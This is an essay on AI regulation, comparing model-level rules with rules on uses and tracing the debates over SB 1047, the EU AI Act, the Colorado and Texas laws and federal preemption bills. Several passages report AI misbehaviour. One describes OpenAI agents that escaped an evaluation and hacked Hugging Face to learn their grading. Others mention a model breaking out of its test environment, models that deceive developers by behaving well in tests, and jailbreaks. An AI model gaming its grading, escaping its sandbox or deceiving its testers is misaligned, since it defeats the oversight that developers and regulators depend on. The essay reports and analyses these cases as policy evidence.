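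Narayanan and Kapoor list some exceptions to their argument. Sexual images of children are harmful however they are used, so it makes sense to train models not to produce them. They say the same of copyrighted text that a model has memorised. They first included sexual images made without the subject's consent, until a reader pointed out that a model cannot tell whether the subject agreed. They corrected the essay, but added that many developers reasonably refuse to generate any nudes, because this hinders honest users much less than refusing to write emails would. The correction suggests that refusals built into a model are worth having when they hinder few innocent users, even if the model cannot tell who is innocent.

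The essay is mainly about misuse, and it says that its argument applies less strongly to bias and accidents. It says that studying the model itself makes sense for bad legal or medical advice.

Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defences where attackers use a model's output. For phishing, that means email scanners and lists of known malicious web addresses. They would keep red-teaming, but have testers ask what attackers can newly do with a model, so that defenders have time to prepare, rather than whether someone can misuse it, since the answer is always yes. They want outsiders to lead this work, because a developer that finds its model is good at hacking, and cannot prevent that use, would have to admit that it is knowingly releasing a hacking tool. They also say policymakers chose 10^26 "rather arbitrarily", which fits Wiener's explanation that the number left out existing models.

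### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor extended the argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. A phishing campaign, they said, involves searching social media, choosing targets, writing the messages, and using the passwords it collects. They argued that no step is malicious in itself and that the plan connecting the steps exists only in the attacker's own code. The first claim is true of most of the steps, but not of logging in with stolen passwords.

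Narayanan and Kapoor object to solving this problem by giving the model more context, such as the user's search history. They argue that this would break a basic rule of computer security, that each part of a system should have only the access it needs. It would also give thieves a new way to get at personal data.

They contrast two strategies. *Nonproliferation* tries to limit who can get powerful AI, through licences, export controls or bans on publishing weights. *Resilience* means making society better able to withstand harm, whatever its source, for example by finding software flaws faster or checking orders for synthetic DNA. They reject nonproliferation because the methods for building capable models are already widely known and training keeps getting cheaper. If nonproliferation did succeed, many products would depend on a few models, so one flaw could affect them all.

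They have since conceded, in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), that restricting access to advanced models might help in the short run and that voluntary testing before release could give defenders more time. But they think open models are only months behind the best closed ones, so a restriction would delay wider access by months at most. They would use that time to strengthen hospitals, schools, power grids and small government agencies, which are poorly defended now.

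Resilience needs money from legislatures and cooperation among many agencies, and Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the American federal government is not known for doing this well. Until somebody does the work, the strategy gives no protection to a hospital with unpatched software, and a delay of a few months would help that hospital more than they suggest. In November 2026, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) called for a broad portfolio of defences with resilience at its centre and alignment (training a model to behave as intended) as one part. This position is closer to that of the defenders of model-level rules than the title of the 2024 essay suggests.

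### O'Keefe's reply, and three cases

Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, agreed with many of Narayanan and Kapoor's points but not with their main claim. He wrote that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the place of use. He argued that choosing between them takes skill, and that blanket statements ruling out one or the other do not help. The technical paper *Position: Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (2026) takes a similar approach to limiting what models can do. It recommends combining controls on the training data, the model itself and the deployed system, because each fails in its own way when used alone.

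O'Keefe's position is easy to accept in general, partly because it leaves open which measure belongs where. That depends on the case.

The example of phishing mostly supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training work equally well whether a person or a model wrote the message. But a company that runs a model on its own servers can also help defend against phishing, because it can look at hundreds of requests from one account and compare them with a real attack after it happens. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this far easier than building safety into the model, and would require anyone who hosts a model to monitor and report misuse.

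AI agents weaken this case somewhat. If an attacker gives one agent the whole job, from finding targets to using their passwords, the model has the full plan in its context, so training it to refuse becomes more useful. But a careful attacker can still divide the work among several accounts or run an open model, so email filters are still necessary.

The source of bias in a benefits decision is harder to locate. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) discusses a program that helped decide which American patients should get extra care. The program measured how ill patients were by the cost of their treatment. Because of inequalities in American health care, Black patients have lower costs than white patients with equivalent conditions, so the program underestimated their needs.

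Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one receives $10,000 of treatment a year and the other $7,000. A model that predicts both costs perfectly will still rank the second patient as needing less care. Testing the model's accuracy would not reveal the error, which lies in the decision to use cost as a measure of illness. The developers missed this error even though they had worried about bias.

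Neither a capability test nor a compute threshold would have caught the problem with the hospital's program. The hospital was not solely at fault, since the people who built the program chose what it should predict. The developer of a general-purpose model, by contrast, may never learn that a benefits office is using it to rank claimants. The developer can reduce some general biases, and Narayanan and Kapoor credit alignment with doing so, but only the office can check who loses money under its own rules.

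The strongest argument for working on the model itself is that it might deceive its own developer, behaving well in tests and then doing something harmful once it has more access. This could happen without a malicious user. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment the most speculative risk they discuss, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. They also expect ordinary caution to catch many failures early. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible ignored the traffic laws, its owners would shut it down long before trusting it with anything important.

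That works for a clumsy robot, but a deceptive one would get important jobs by doing well at minor ones. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception separately, as an engineering problem. Developers can test for it, examine the model's internals and use other AI systems to help detect it. This programme is reasonable, but most of it is work on the model itself, which only the developer can readily do when the model is closed.

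*The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes a 2026 incident in which hundreds of OpenAI agents got onto the internet during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how OpenAI was grading them. This was cheating more than the patient deception that worries safety researchers. The incident matters to lawmakers because it happened during the developer's own tests, where a rule about hiring, lending or medical care would not have applied. Better isolation of the test environment might have stopped the agents whatever their training inclined them to do, so even in this case safety depended on more than the model.

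### The engineers' version

Safety engineers dealt with a similar problem in aircraft, cars and medical devices long before language models existed. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) use "downstream" for this traditional safety work, which assesses a system in the setting where people will use it. AI companies do "upstream" safety work under their frontier frameworks when they assess a model's general abilities apart from any particular use.

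McDermid and colleagues give the example of a humanoid robot. In a care home, it might have to work close to frail people who move unpredictably, so engineers would limit the force it can apply. In a factory, the people most at risk from the same robot would probably be maintenance staff, and the most important safeguard might be a way to switch off its autonomy before they came near it. A test of the robot's strength would be useful in both places, but engineers could not choose the right safeguard from the result alone.

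Downstream analysis starts from a hazard, a situation that could lead to harm, such as a syringe pump delivering the wrong dose. Engineers work back from the hazard to the faults that could cause it, then add controls until the risk is acceptable. In many industries, they present their reasoning and evidence to a regulator as a *safety case*, which covers one application in a defined environment. They also ask whether the system is safe when it works exactly as its designers intended, a test the health-care program would have failed even though no part of it was broken.

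Car makers have tried to assess some components without knowing where they will be used, roughly as upstream testers do with models. One of the York team advised on an electric motor that could drive a single wheel or a whole axle, in several combinations. Analysing every possible arrangement turned out to be harder than analysing an actual car. A general-purpose model has far more possible uses than a motor.

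McDermid and colleagues note that engineers may aim for fewer than one dangerous failure in a million operations, while attempts to jailbreak a model can succeed tens of percent of the time. Whether that rate is unacceptable depends on what the model is used for. Engineers can also combine several imperfect controls, provided they do not fail together. Suppose three filters each miss one dangerous request in 100. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss the same request 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 of the time, or once in a million. If all three run on the same underlying model and make the same mistakes, together they still miss one in 100. Plans that rely on one AI system to check another therefore warrant caution, especially if both were trained on the same data.

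Upstream tests still have a place in this scheme, because downstream engineers can use them to decide what to look for. Developers know, for instance, that models often do badly in conditions unlike their training data. The engineers of a self-driving car can then ask, for example, whether a car trained on French roads would misread German signs. But they do most such work by hand, which McDermid and colleagues concede is unworkable at the scale and speed of general-purpose AI. The engineers' method is better developed than anything upstream, but nobody has shown that it can work at that scale and speed.

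Kroll and colleagues go further and describe safety as an *emergent* property, one that comes from the way the parts of a system interact and is hard to find in any single part. Boeing, for example, argued to regulators that a subsystem's good record in a military tanker was enough evidence to use it in the 737 MAX. The subsystem worked differently in the new aircraft, the company did not tell pilots about key differences, and a series of fatal accidents followed. Similarly, passing laboratory tests may not show that a model is safe to use in a hospital.

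Kroll and colleagues accept that components must be tested, but they reject questions about risk "from AI" itself, especially from systems that do not yet exist. Their method does not require them to reject these questions. An AI laboratory is also a system of people, incentives, software and tight deadlines, and the attack on Hugging Face looks very much like the accidents they study.

Kroll and colleagues also warn about the "moral crumple zone", a person who absorbs the blame for a failure of the whole system. In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving cars hit and killed a cyclist whom its software had failed to recognise, and prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. Some use-based rules could have a similar effect. If the law simply moves duties from the developer to the hospital, the hospital may pass them on to a nurse who is supposed to catch the software's mistakes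 but has no means of doing so.

Another essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies*, recommends starting from a harm, rather than from the model or the deployer, and tracing everything that contributes to it. Nearly 1,400 people died in Hurricane Katrina, when the levees around New Orleans failed and so did neglected public services and other infrastructure. The United States then spent $14.5 billion on flood defences around the city, which were worth building but dealt with only one of the causes.

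### Harms outside the thresholds

Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, points out that American policymakers have used "safety" in two different senses. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights counted discrimination as a safety issue, while SB 1047 was about mass casualties and very large financial damage. A model could therefore meet either standard and fail the other.

Frontier rules mostly use the second sense. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, names four systemic risks for providers to assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Providers that sign the code must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, so they could choose to examine large-scale discrimination even though it is not one of the four. The American state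 laws define catastrophic risk narrowly, which leaves less room for considering discrimination.

The Google DeepMind and OpenAI frameworks that McDermid and colleagues reviewed had no category for discrimination, so bias in a model would not have triggered stronger safeguards. NVIDIA and Cohere reportedly include discrimination in theirs.

*AI as Normal Technology* gives a much longer list of large-scale harms that fall short of catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor expect these to matter more than catastrophic risks if AI develops like earlier technologies. The table below shows some of them with the rules most likely to apply.

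| Harm | Why frontier rules tend to miss it | Rules that may apply |
|---|---|---|
| Biased decisions about benefits, jobs or loans | Small models can cause it, and each decision affects one person at a time | EU AI Act's high-risk chapter; US guidance for federal agencies; civil-rights law |
| Surveillance of the public or of workers | The system does what its buyer wants, so there is no misuse or loss of control to detect | EU AI Act's bans on certain uses, including some facial recognition; privacy and employment law |
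| Social harms from recommendation feeds | The algorithms that rank posts need not be general-purpose models | EU Digital Services Act, for the largest platforms |
| Job losses, rising inequality and concentration of power | Many organisations contribute, and no single model is responsible | Mostly labour, tax and competition law |

Some harms to individual users are also easy to miss. The Knight essay on risk governance mentions people who suffered mental or physical harm after using chatbots. A model's safety training can become less effective during long conversations, so a test of single questions may not reveal the problem.

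### The separate layer of law

Defenders of frontier rules reply that separate laws cover discrimination and surveillance, as Heim and Koessler argue about bias. The Knight essay describes several rules on particular uses. American federal agencies, for example, must manage the risks of each use of AI that could affect people's rights or safety, under guidance that the Biden administration issued and the Trump administration reissued in 2025.

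Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is compatible with this reply. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, notes that they object to aggressive safety laws such as SB 1047, but that their reasoning does not extend to laws on deepfakes, misinformation or other present harms.

The reply is sound as a point about drafting. Adding discrimination to a 10^26 rule would not help a claimant whose benefits office uses a small model. But the reply assumes that the other laws exist and that somebody enforces them. The federal guidance does not bind private landlords or employers, and it largely leaves agencies to test their own systems. Surveillance is even harder to address, because the government that would have to restrict it often buys the technology. Tech Policy Press' *The Siren Song of AI Safety* adds that standards and reporting requirements can leave in place the surveillance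 and loss of worker power that help make AI profitable.

Even with good laws in both layers, a benefits office may know little about the weaknesses of the model it has bought, and the developer may not know that the office exists. The EU AI Act partly addresses this by requiring providers of general-purpose models to tell companies that build on those models what they can and can't do. McDermid and colleagues also want regulators to share what they learn. Under their proposal, a maritime agency would assess an AI system that plans ships' voyages, with advice from a national AI regulator that understands the underlying model. If the agency found a fault that could also affect trains or hospitals, it would tell the national regulator, which could warn the other regulators.

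## Two opposed coalitions for regulating uses instead of models

The argument that safety depends on context appeals to two coalitions that agree on little else. Andrew Ng, a number of venture investors and many open-source developers use it to keep lawmakers from regulating model developers. Civil rights groups, consumer advocates, unions and many scholars of AI ethics also want the law to regulate uses, but their aim is to place binding duties on any employer, landlord or public agency that lets software decide about people. Both coalitions can endorse the slogan "regulate uses, not models", but they tend to take opposite sides on actual bills.

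### Ng's electric motor

In *Blenders Versus Bombs* (Ng, 2024), a mid-2024 letter to readers of his newsletter, Ng separates technologies, which are tools with many uses, from applications, which are built to meet a particular need. An electric motor is a technology that becomes part of an application when someone puts it in a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. Ng argues that if the law made motor makers liable whenever anyone used a motor to do harm, they would close down or sell motors too weak for most purposes. The world might then have fewer guided bombs, but it would also have no dialysis machines. Regulators who focus on applications can work out what makes a blender safe and ban some kinds of munitions altogether.

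The argument is strongest where the developer cannot comply. Ng points out that nobody knew how to stop people from fine-tuning the safety training out of an open model, and that researchers at Anthropic had published a jailbreak that worked on leading models and was hard to defend against. A developer who is liable for misuse but cannot prevent it can only make the model worse or keep it private.

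Understanding AI's *Governor Newsom vetoed California's most controversial AI safety bill* (2024) offers a similar analogy. In its hypothetical, legislators in 1984 fear that terrorists will use computer chips to set off bombs and that voyeurs will hide tiny cameras in locker rooms, so they order Intel to certify that it has taken reasonable care to stop each new chip from enabling such harm. Intel would struggle to do so, because the same image sensor can go into a phone or a hidden camera. The article suggests that legislators instead ask questions that can be investigated and answered, such as whether self-driving cars need stricter rules or whether companies' hiring systems discriminate.

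Language models differ from motors and chips in two ways. A motor maker knows how fast its motor turns and prints the figure on the label, but the developer of a general-purpose model often cannot say what the model can do. A motor also gives a bomb-maker nothing that another motor would not, while the worry is that future models will supply the expertise that most would-be attackers lack.

Ng was also attacking a harsher rule than the one California's legislature eventually passed. Goldman (2024) reports in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* that Senator Wiener insisted the state could sue only if a developer failed to test its model or take precautions, and a catastrophe followed. Kohler and Klaus (2024) add in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* that ordinary tort law already requires AI developers to take reasonable care that their products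 do not hurt people; car makers are subject to the same law and have stayed in business.

Ng's point about fine-tuning is true, but defenders of model-level rules see it as a reason to test a model before publishing it. A reader who commented on the Understanding AI article proposed choosing between these views based on how dangerous AI might become. In the reader's view, regulating finished systems is enough if AI will only ever be as dangerous as computer chips, but governments should treat its components more like fissile material if it might become as dangerous as nuclear weapons. The motor analogy is therefore likely to persuade only people who already expect the risks to stay modest.

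### The applicant who never learns why

Ng's distinction between technologies and applications could equally support extensive regulation. If the risk lies in applications, then the law should be strict about software that screens tenants or sets insurance premiums, as the second coalition wants.

Civil rights and consumer groups want duties on whoever holds the records of automated decisions, such as telling people that software is judging them, checking its decisions for bias, and giving those it turns down reasons and a route of appeal. The usual objection is that discrimination is already illegal, but a job applicant may have an excellent case under existing law and never find out. Suppose an employer receives 2,000 applications and its software discards 1,700 of them before anyone reads them. Each rejected applicant sees only their own rejection email. If the software marks down older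 people, the evidence is in the pattern across all 1,700 rejections, which only the employer and its supplier can see.

Existing law sometimes works without such duties. In 2023 Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells hiring software, after more than 100 employers that used it had turned him down. In July 2024 a federal judge let part of his case go forward, on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. But his case is unusual, because few people apply for 100 jobs through the same software, notice a pattern and find a lawyer.

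This coalition also has a weakness, because its concerns extend to almost every important decision. A law that covers jobs, loans, housing, schools, insurance and medicine covers most of the economy, including many firms that bought software they don't understand.

### The fight over SB 1047

Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. In its final form, the bill applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to publish and follow a safety and security protocol, take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms" such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage, keep the ability to shut down models in their control, and undergo an outside audit every year. Other parts of the bill attracted little attention. Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?*, which the policy writer Dean Ball published the day after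 the veto, mentions identity checks on data-centre customers, protection for whistleblowers and a state-owned computing cluster.

The loudest opposition came after the state senate approved the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May 2024. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that it would stifle open-source development and discourage investment and small businesses. Y Combinator, which funds start-ups, also opposed the bill, as did Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford. OpenAI opposed it too, and said that Congress should make the rules.

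Open weights were the hardest problem. Understanding AI argued that Wiener could have won over much of the industry by covering only closed models, because the big laboratories already took many of the precautions the bill required. But the bill also made the developer of an open model, such as Meta's Llama, responsible for versions other people created, and Meta's lawyers might well have advised against releasing anything above the threshold. Wiener's supporters answered that amendments had largely dealt with this. Under one amendment, anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning a model would have taken over responsibility for the result.

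Some objections came from people who sympathised with the bill's purpose. Yacine Jernite, a researcher at Hugging Face, told Goldman that making developers more accountable fit positions his company had already taken. He worried that the drafters had considered only big firms selling products. Public bodies, charities and coalitions of researchers might also train large models, and outsiders learn a lot from those models. Dario Amodei of Anthropic thought in June that legislation was premature and the industry should first agree on a policy for handling dangerous capabilities. By the time of the final vote, Anthropic was warning of serious misuse within one to three years, a forecast that supporters of the bill quoted.

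According to Kohler and Klaus, opponents also complained that the bill did nothing about disinformation, discrimination or job losses. This is the second coalition's complaint, but some of the opponents who made it did not want strict laws on those subjects. The supporters were also a mixed group. They included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk, and more than 100 members of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. Ball's unkind explanation is that the actors disliked AI in general and that some of them did not believe in catastrophic risk. Still, these union members helped to campaign for a bill about the largest models, although the slogan would suggest that they belonged with those who want to regulate uses.

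The legislature passed the bill in late August, and Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, regardless of whether anyone was using the system in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

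These complaints imply different remedies. If small models can be dangerous, a legislature should test more models, perhaps after lowering the threshold, but if context is what matters, it should stop sorting models by size and write rules for hospitals and banks. Newsom did not choose between these remedies. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and by his own count he signed 17 other AI bills from the same session.

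Newsom's later decisions are more informative than his veto message. In September 2025 he signed SB 53, which identifies models by the same 10^26 figure as SB 1047 and takes no more account of context, but requires much less of developers. Two weeks later he vetoed SB 7, a union-backed bill regulating the use of software to discipline and dismiss workers, because it would have required notices from businesses using even innocuous tools. How much a law demanded seems to have mattered more to him than whether it regulated models or uses.

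Wiener had told Goldman that other bills in the legislature would deal with discrimination and deepfakes. One of them, AB 2930, would have made employers, lenders and others assess their automated decision tools for bias. Business groups fought it, and its author narrowed it to employment. At the end of August 2024, just as SB 1047 was passing, she gave up on bringing it to a final vote.

### Europe in 2023, with the sides reversed

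The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, published in April 2021, came close to regulating only uses. It sorted AI systems by purpose, banned a few uses and put duties on high-risk ones such as hiring and credit scoring. It had no rules for models with no particular purpose. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the European Parliament and the member states had to decide whether to add them.

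In April 2023 the AI Now Institute, a New York research group known for criticising the power of large technology companies, published a policy brief urging EU lawmakers to cover general-purpose models in the AI Act. About fifty experts and organisations supported it, including Timnit Gebru, a leading critic of the idea that AI safety is mainly about future catastrophes. Their camp usually talks about harm in particular settings, but they argued that general-purpose models carry risks of their own, because a developer's choice of training data can pass bias or private information to every product built on the model. A small company that buys access cannot repair the data. They warned that if the Act covered only applications, the developer could use a standard disclaimer to shift all responsibility to its customers.

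Unlike the frontier laws that came later, their proposal called for a broad definition of general-purpose AI, with no compute threshold, and for scrutiny of data and design from the beginning of development. They also warned against narrow tests that companies could treat as a box-ticking exercise. The group accepted model-level rules but objected to limiting them to the largest models and to catastrophic risks.

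In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper opposing binding rules for foundation models. They argued, much as Ng later did, that the risks lay in applications of the technology. They wanted developers to follow codes of conduct and publish basic facts about their models, with no penalties at first. France and Germany each had a young AI company to protect, Mistral in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg, and a former French digital minister was advising Mistral.

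That December, negotiators compromised on two tiers of duties for general-purpose models in the Act, separated by the 10^25 threshold. The threshold helped make the deal possible because it confined the heavier duties to very few models. The three governments accepted the rules on high-risk uses, which some American investors wanted removed, and opposed only the rules on general-purpose models. Their position was consistent with Ng's argument for regulating uses instead of models.

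### When legislatures proposed rules on use

The first coalition has had several chances to support use-based rules in American states. In December 2024, Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican state representative in Texas, filed HB 1709, which covered AI systems that played a substantial part in decisions about matters such as jobs, credit, housing and health care. The bill would have required developers, distributors and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and deployers to carry out regular impact assessments. It exempted small businesses and banned a few uses, including social scoring.

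Ball had been warning against this kind of law since the SB 1047 veto. He thought it premature to write rules for uses that businesses were still discovering. He also expected "high-stakes decisions" to become a broader legal category than it sounds, like "critical infrastructure", which includes casinos and ballparks. He wrote that prospective contractors to the state of California already had to document all their uses of generative AI. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan argued that laws like the Texas bill burden far more people than rules on frontier models do. They preferred to regulate the companies at the frontier.

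This is plainly right about who has to do the paperwork. Suppose a frontier law costs ten developers $5 million each, for a total of $50 million, while a law on automated decisions costs 40,000 businesses $5,000 each, for a total of $200 million, and most of those businesses have no compliance staff. But the comparison leaves out the benefits. Those 40,000 businesses may be making decisions about millions of people, and a frontier law would not help someone whose loan application one of them wrongly refused.

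Capriglione replaced his earlier bill with a much narrower one, which became law in June 2025 as the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA). It mostly prohibits private companies from building or using AI for bad purposes, such as intentional discrimination or producing child sexual abuse material. A company whose software discriminates by accident is unlikely to violate it.

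Colorado went further and then retreated. Its 2024 act, SB 24-205, was the first broad American law on automated decisions. It applied to any AI system that was a substantial factor in a "consequential decision" about education, work, lending, housing, insurance, health care, legal services or essential public services. Developers and deployers both had to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination. Deployers also had to assess the system every year, tell people that it was in use, and offer those they turned down an explanation and, where feasible, an appeal to a human. Developers had to give deployers the information they needed to meet these duties, and tell the state attorney general if they learned that the system had caused discrimination.

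Governor Jared Polis signed the act in May 2024 despite stated reservations, and asked the legislature to improve it before it took effect in February 2026. The legislature tried and failed in the spring of 2025. At a special session that August, technology companies, consumer advocates and unions came close to a settlement, but it collapsed over how much liability developers should share with deployers. Legislators instead postponed the start date to 30 June 2026. The dispute shows that legislators who regulate uses still have to decide what to require of the companies that build the systems.

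The act never took effect. xAI, Musk's AI company, and the federal Justice Department sued over it, and the legislature replaced it before any court ruled. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the replacement, SB26-189, which Polis signed on 14 May 2026, as based on notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the replacement dropped many important safety and testing requirements. Musk had publicly backed SB 1047, a strict bill regulating models, two years before his company challenged this law regulating uses in court.

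Some members of the first coalition do seem to mean what they say. Ng told Goldman that he would love to see a law against non-consensual deepfake pornography, and Meta and Google supported the federal Take It Down Act of 2025, which made it a crime to publish such images. IBM asked the US Senate in 2023 to regulate risky uses of AI and to require impact assessments for them. Ball never claimed to want broad rules on use, and he attacked them in the same article in which he welcomed the veto. A person can also object to Colorado's definitions without opposing every law on automated decisions.

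Still, the first coalition has supported bans on particular abuses much more readily than general duties on employers, lenders and their suppliers. Such duties have done badly even where they passed. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares state bills on frontier models and finds that the strictest versions failed, while modest ones resembling existing industry practice became law. Regulation of uses in Colorado and Texas has followed a similar pattern, which suggests that moving from models to uses does not by itself make strong regulation easier to pass.

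### Congress and the states

A federal law preempts state laws when it overrides them on the same subject. Preemption is a sharper test of the first coalition's slogan, because a bill could override state laws on models and leave laws on uses alone. The first serious attempt covered both. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state laws that regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. Andreessen Horowitz supported it. Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that it would have replaced every state law aimed specifically at AI with "essentially nothing". The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

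President Trump then tried to override state AI laws without Congress. Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, set up a Justice Department task force solely to challenge those laws, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. The order criticised Colorado's use-based law by name. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome" national standard. In July the Federal Trade Commission invited comments on a theory that federal rules implicitly preempt laws like Colorado's where they conflict. EPIC answered that neither the president nor the commission has the power to cancel a state law. Broadband Breakfast points out that none of these moves is a statute.

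The most important proposal in Congress is the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft published on 4 June 2026 by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would create national versions of the duties in California's and Illinois's frontier laws. In return, for three years states could not enforce any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. They could still apply general laws and regulate how people use AI. Obernolte and Trahan argued in *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Bloomberg Government) that AI's risks cross state lines. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who joined them, warned in *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) that fifty different state laws would let China get ahead.

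OpenAI had asked for something similar two days before. Khan (2026), of the Institute for Security and Technology, describes its plan for "reverse federalism", in which Congress would write recent and pending state laws into federal law. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 in 2024, but by 2026 it was asking for national rules on models, so it no longer fits comfortably among those who want the law to regulate only uses.

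In principle, the draft should have suited the second coalition, since states would have kept their power to regulate uses. Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, doubts that courts would accept the line between development and use. He expects judges to consider a law's practical effect rather than its label, and cites a case in which federal law prevented California from regulating how slaughterhouses operate, so the state banned the sale of meat from certain pigs instead. The Supreme Court struck down the ban, ruling that it in effect told slaughterhouses how to operate.

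A state law requiring companies to stop their chatbots from having sexual conversations with children appears to regulate use. But if a company can comply only by retraining the model, the law also affects development, which the draft defines to include fine-tuning. Bullock is unsure whether such laws would survive, but he is almost certain that the draft would displace Colorado's new law, TRAIGA, and some of California's privacy rules on automated decisions. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* reports a shorter list from Trahan's office: the three state frontier laws, a California law on disclosing training data, and part of another on watermarking.

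Bullock called the draft the best federal plan yet for frontier AI but thought it would do more harm than good as written. He would accept a straight exchange of state frontier laws for federal ones. People from both parties objected more strongly. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), told Roll Call that the bill would turn the minimum standards in state law into a federal ceiling. Brendan Steinhauser, a former Republican campaign strategist who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, liked the draft's attention to loss of control but said it did not justify stopping states from passing safeguards. A commission of House Democrats said the draft did not meet the enormity of the moment. NetChoice, a technology trade group, supported the effort in general but feared the audits would expose trade secrets.

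Seven weeks later, the sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which keeps the 10^26 threshold (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). The largest developers would have to undergo an outside assessment at least every six months, and the federal government could suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Houchin defended the bill by pointing to an AI system that had broken out of its developer's test environment that same week (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

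The new preemption clause lists subjects instead of using the word "development". *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), as published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, would bar states from putting new duties on developers to tell the public about catastrophic risks, submit to outside audits of how they manage those risks, or report incidents. That would displace the main parts of the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws. A Colorado-style duty to explain a rejected loan looks safe from preemption, but a duty on developers to report discrimination is less so. The clause on incident reports covers "safety or security incidents" and doesn't say that its list of examples is complete, so a court could read it broadly enough to include a biased hiring tool. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Carson's group, ARI, still objected to the preemption and to the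 lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations.

| Proposal | What states could no longer do | What states could still do |
|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | Enforce laws aimed at AI models, AI systems or automated decisions, for ten years | Enforce general laws that treat AI like anything else |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Specifically regulate the development of AI models, for three years | Enforce general laws; regulate use and deployment |
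| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Put new duties on developers concerning disclosure of catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports | Enforce general laws; regulate deployers and users; protect minors; set terms for their own purchases |
| Trahan's revised summary, November 2026 | Keep laws that protect people less than the federal one | Keep laws that protect people more |

The last row of the table reflects a change in politics as well as drafting. Democrats will control the House from January 2027, and on 19 November 2026 Trahan published a summary of a revised bill with what she calls "floor preemption". Targeted News Service carried her announcement, which said that the full text would follow. A federal floor would answer Carson's complaint about a ceiling. It would also remove much of what companies hoped to gain, because any state could still set stricter rules and companies would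 again face different rules in different states. In October, Londono (2026) reviewed a separate framework from Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* for the libertarian Cato Institute. Londono insisted that a federal law must be unifying and preemptive to help consumers and industry.

Someone would also have to decide which state laws count as more protective. That should be easy when New York requires an incident report within 72 hours and a federal law allows 15 days. It would be harder to compare a state's strict yearly audits with more frequent but less strict federal ones. As of early December 2026, Congress had passed none of these bills, and the New York and Illinois laws were due to take effect within a month.

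## Giving affected communities a say, and assessing impacts on them

Nearly all the duties in these laws fall on developers, deployers and auditors. The people a system makes decisions about get at most a notice or a chance to appeal. Critics of model-level rules would also give affected communities a say before an organisation starts using a system, and would have the organisation carry out an impact assessment, a documented study of whom the system may harm, how, and what the organisation will do about it.

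Community participation and impact assessment are both older than modern AI. American federal agencies have had to write environmental impact statements for major projects since 1970, and city planners were arguing about public participation before that.

### From a leaflet to a veto

The word "participation" covers very different amounts of power. Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the US housing department on participation, ranked them in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), an article about federal programmes for poor neighbourhoods. The table lists her eight rungs from the bottom up, with invented examples from a benefits office that is choosing software.

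| Rung | What people get | In a benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation; therapy | No influence, since officials want only to win people over or to "cure" them of their objections | The supplier shows claimants how good the software is |
| Informing | Facts about a decision | A leaflet about the new system |
| Consultation | A chance to give views that officials may ignore | A survey of claimants |
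| Placation | A few seats on a committee, where the others can outvote them | Two claimants on a board of twelve |
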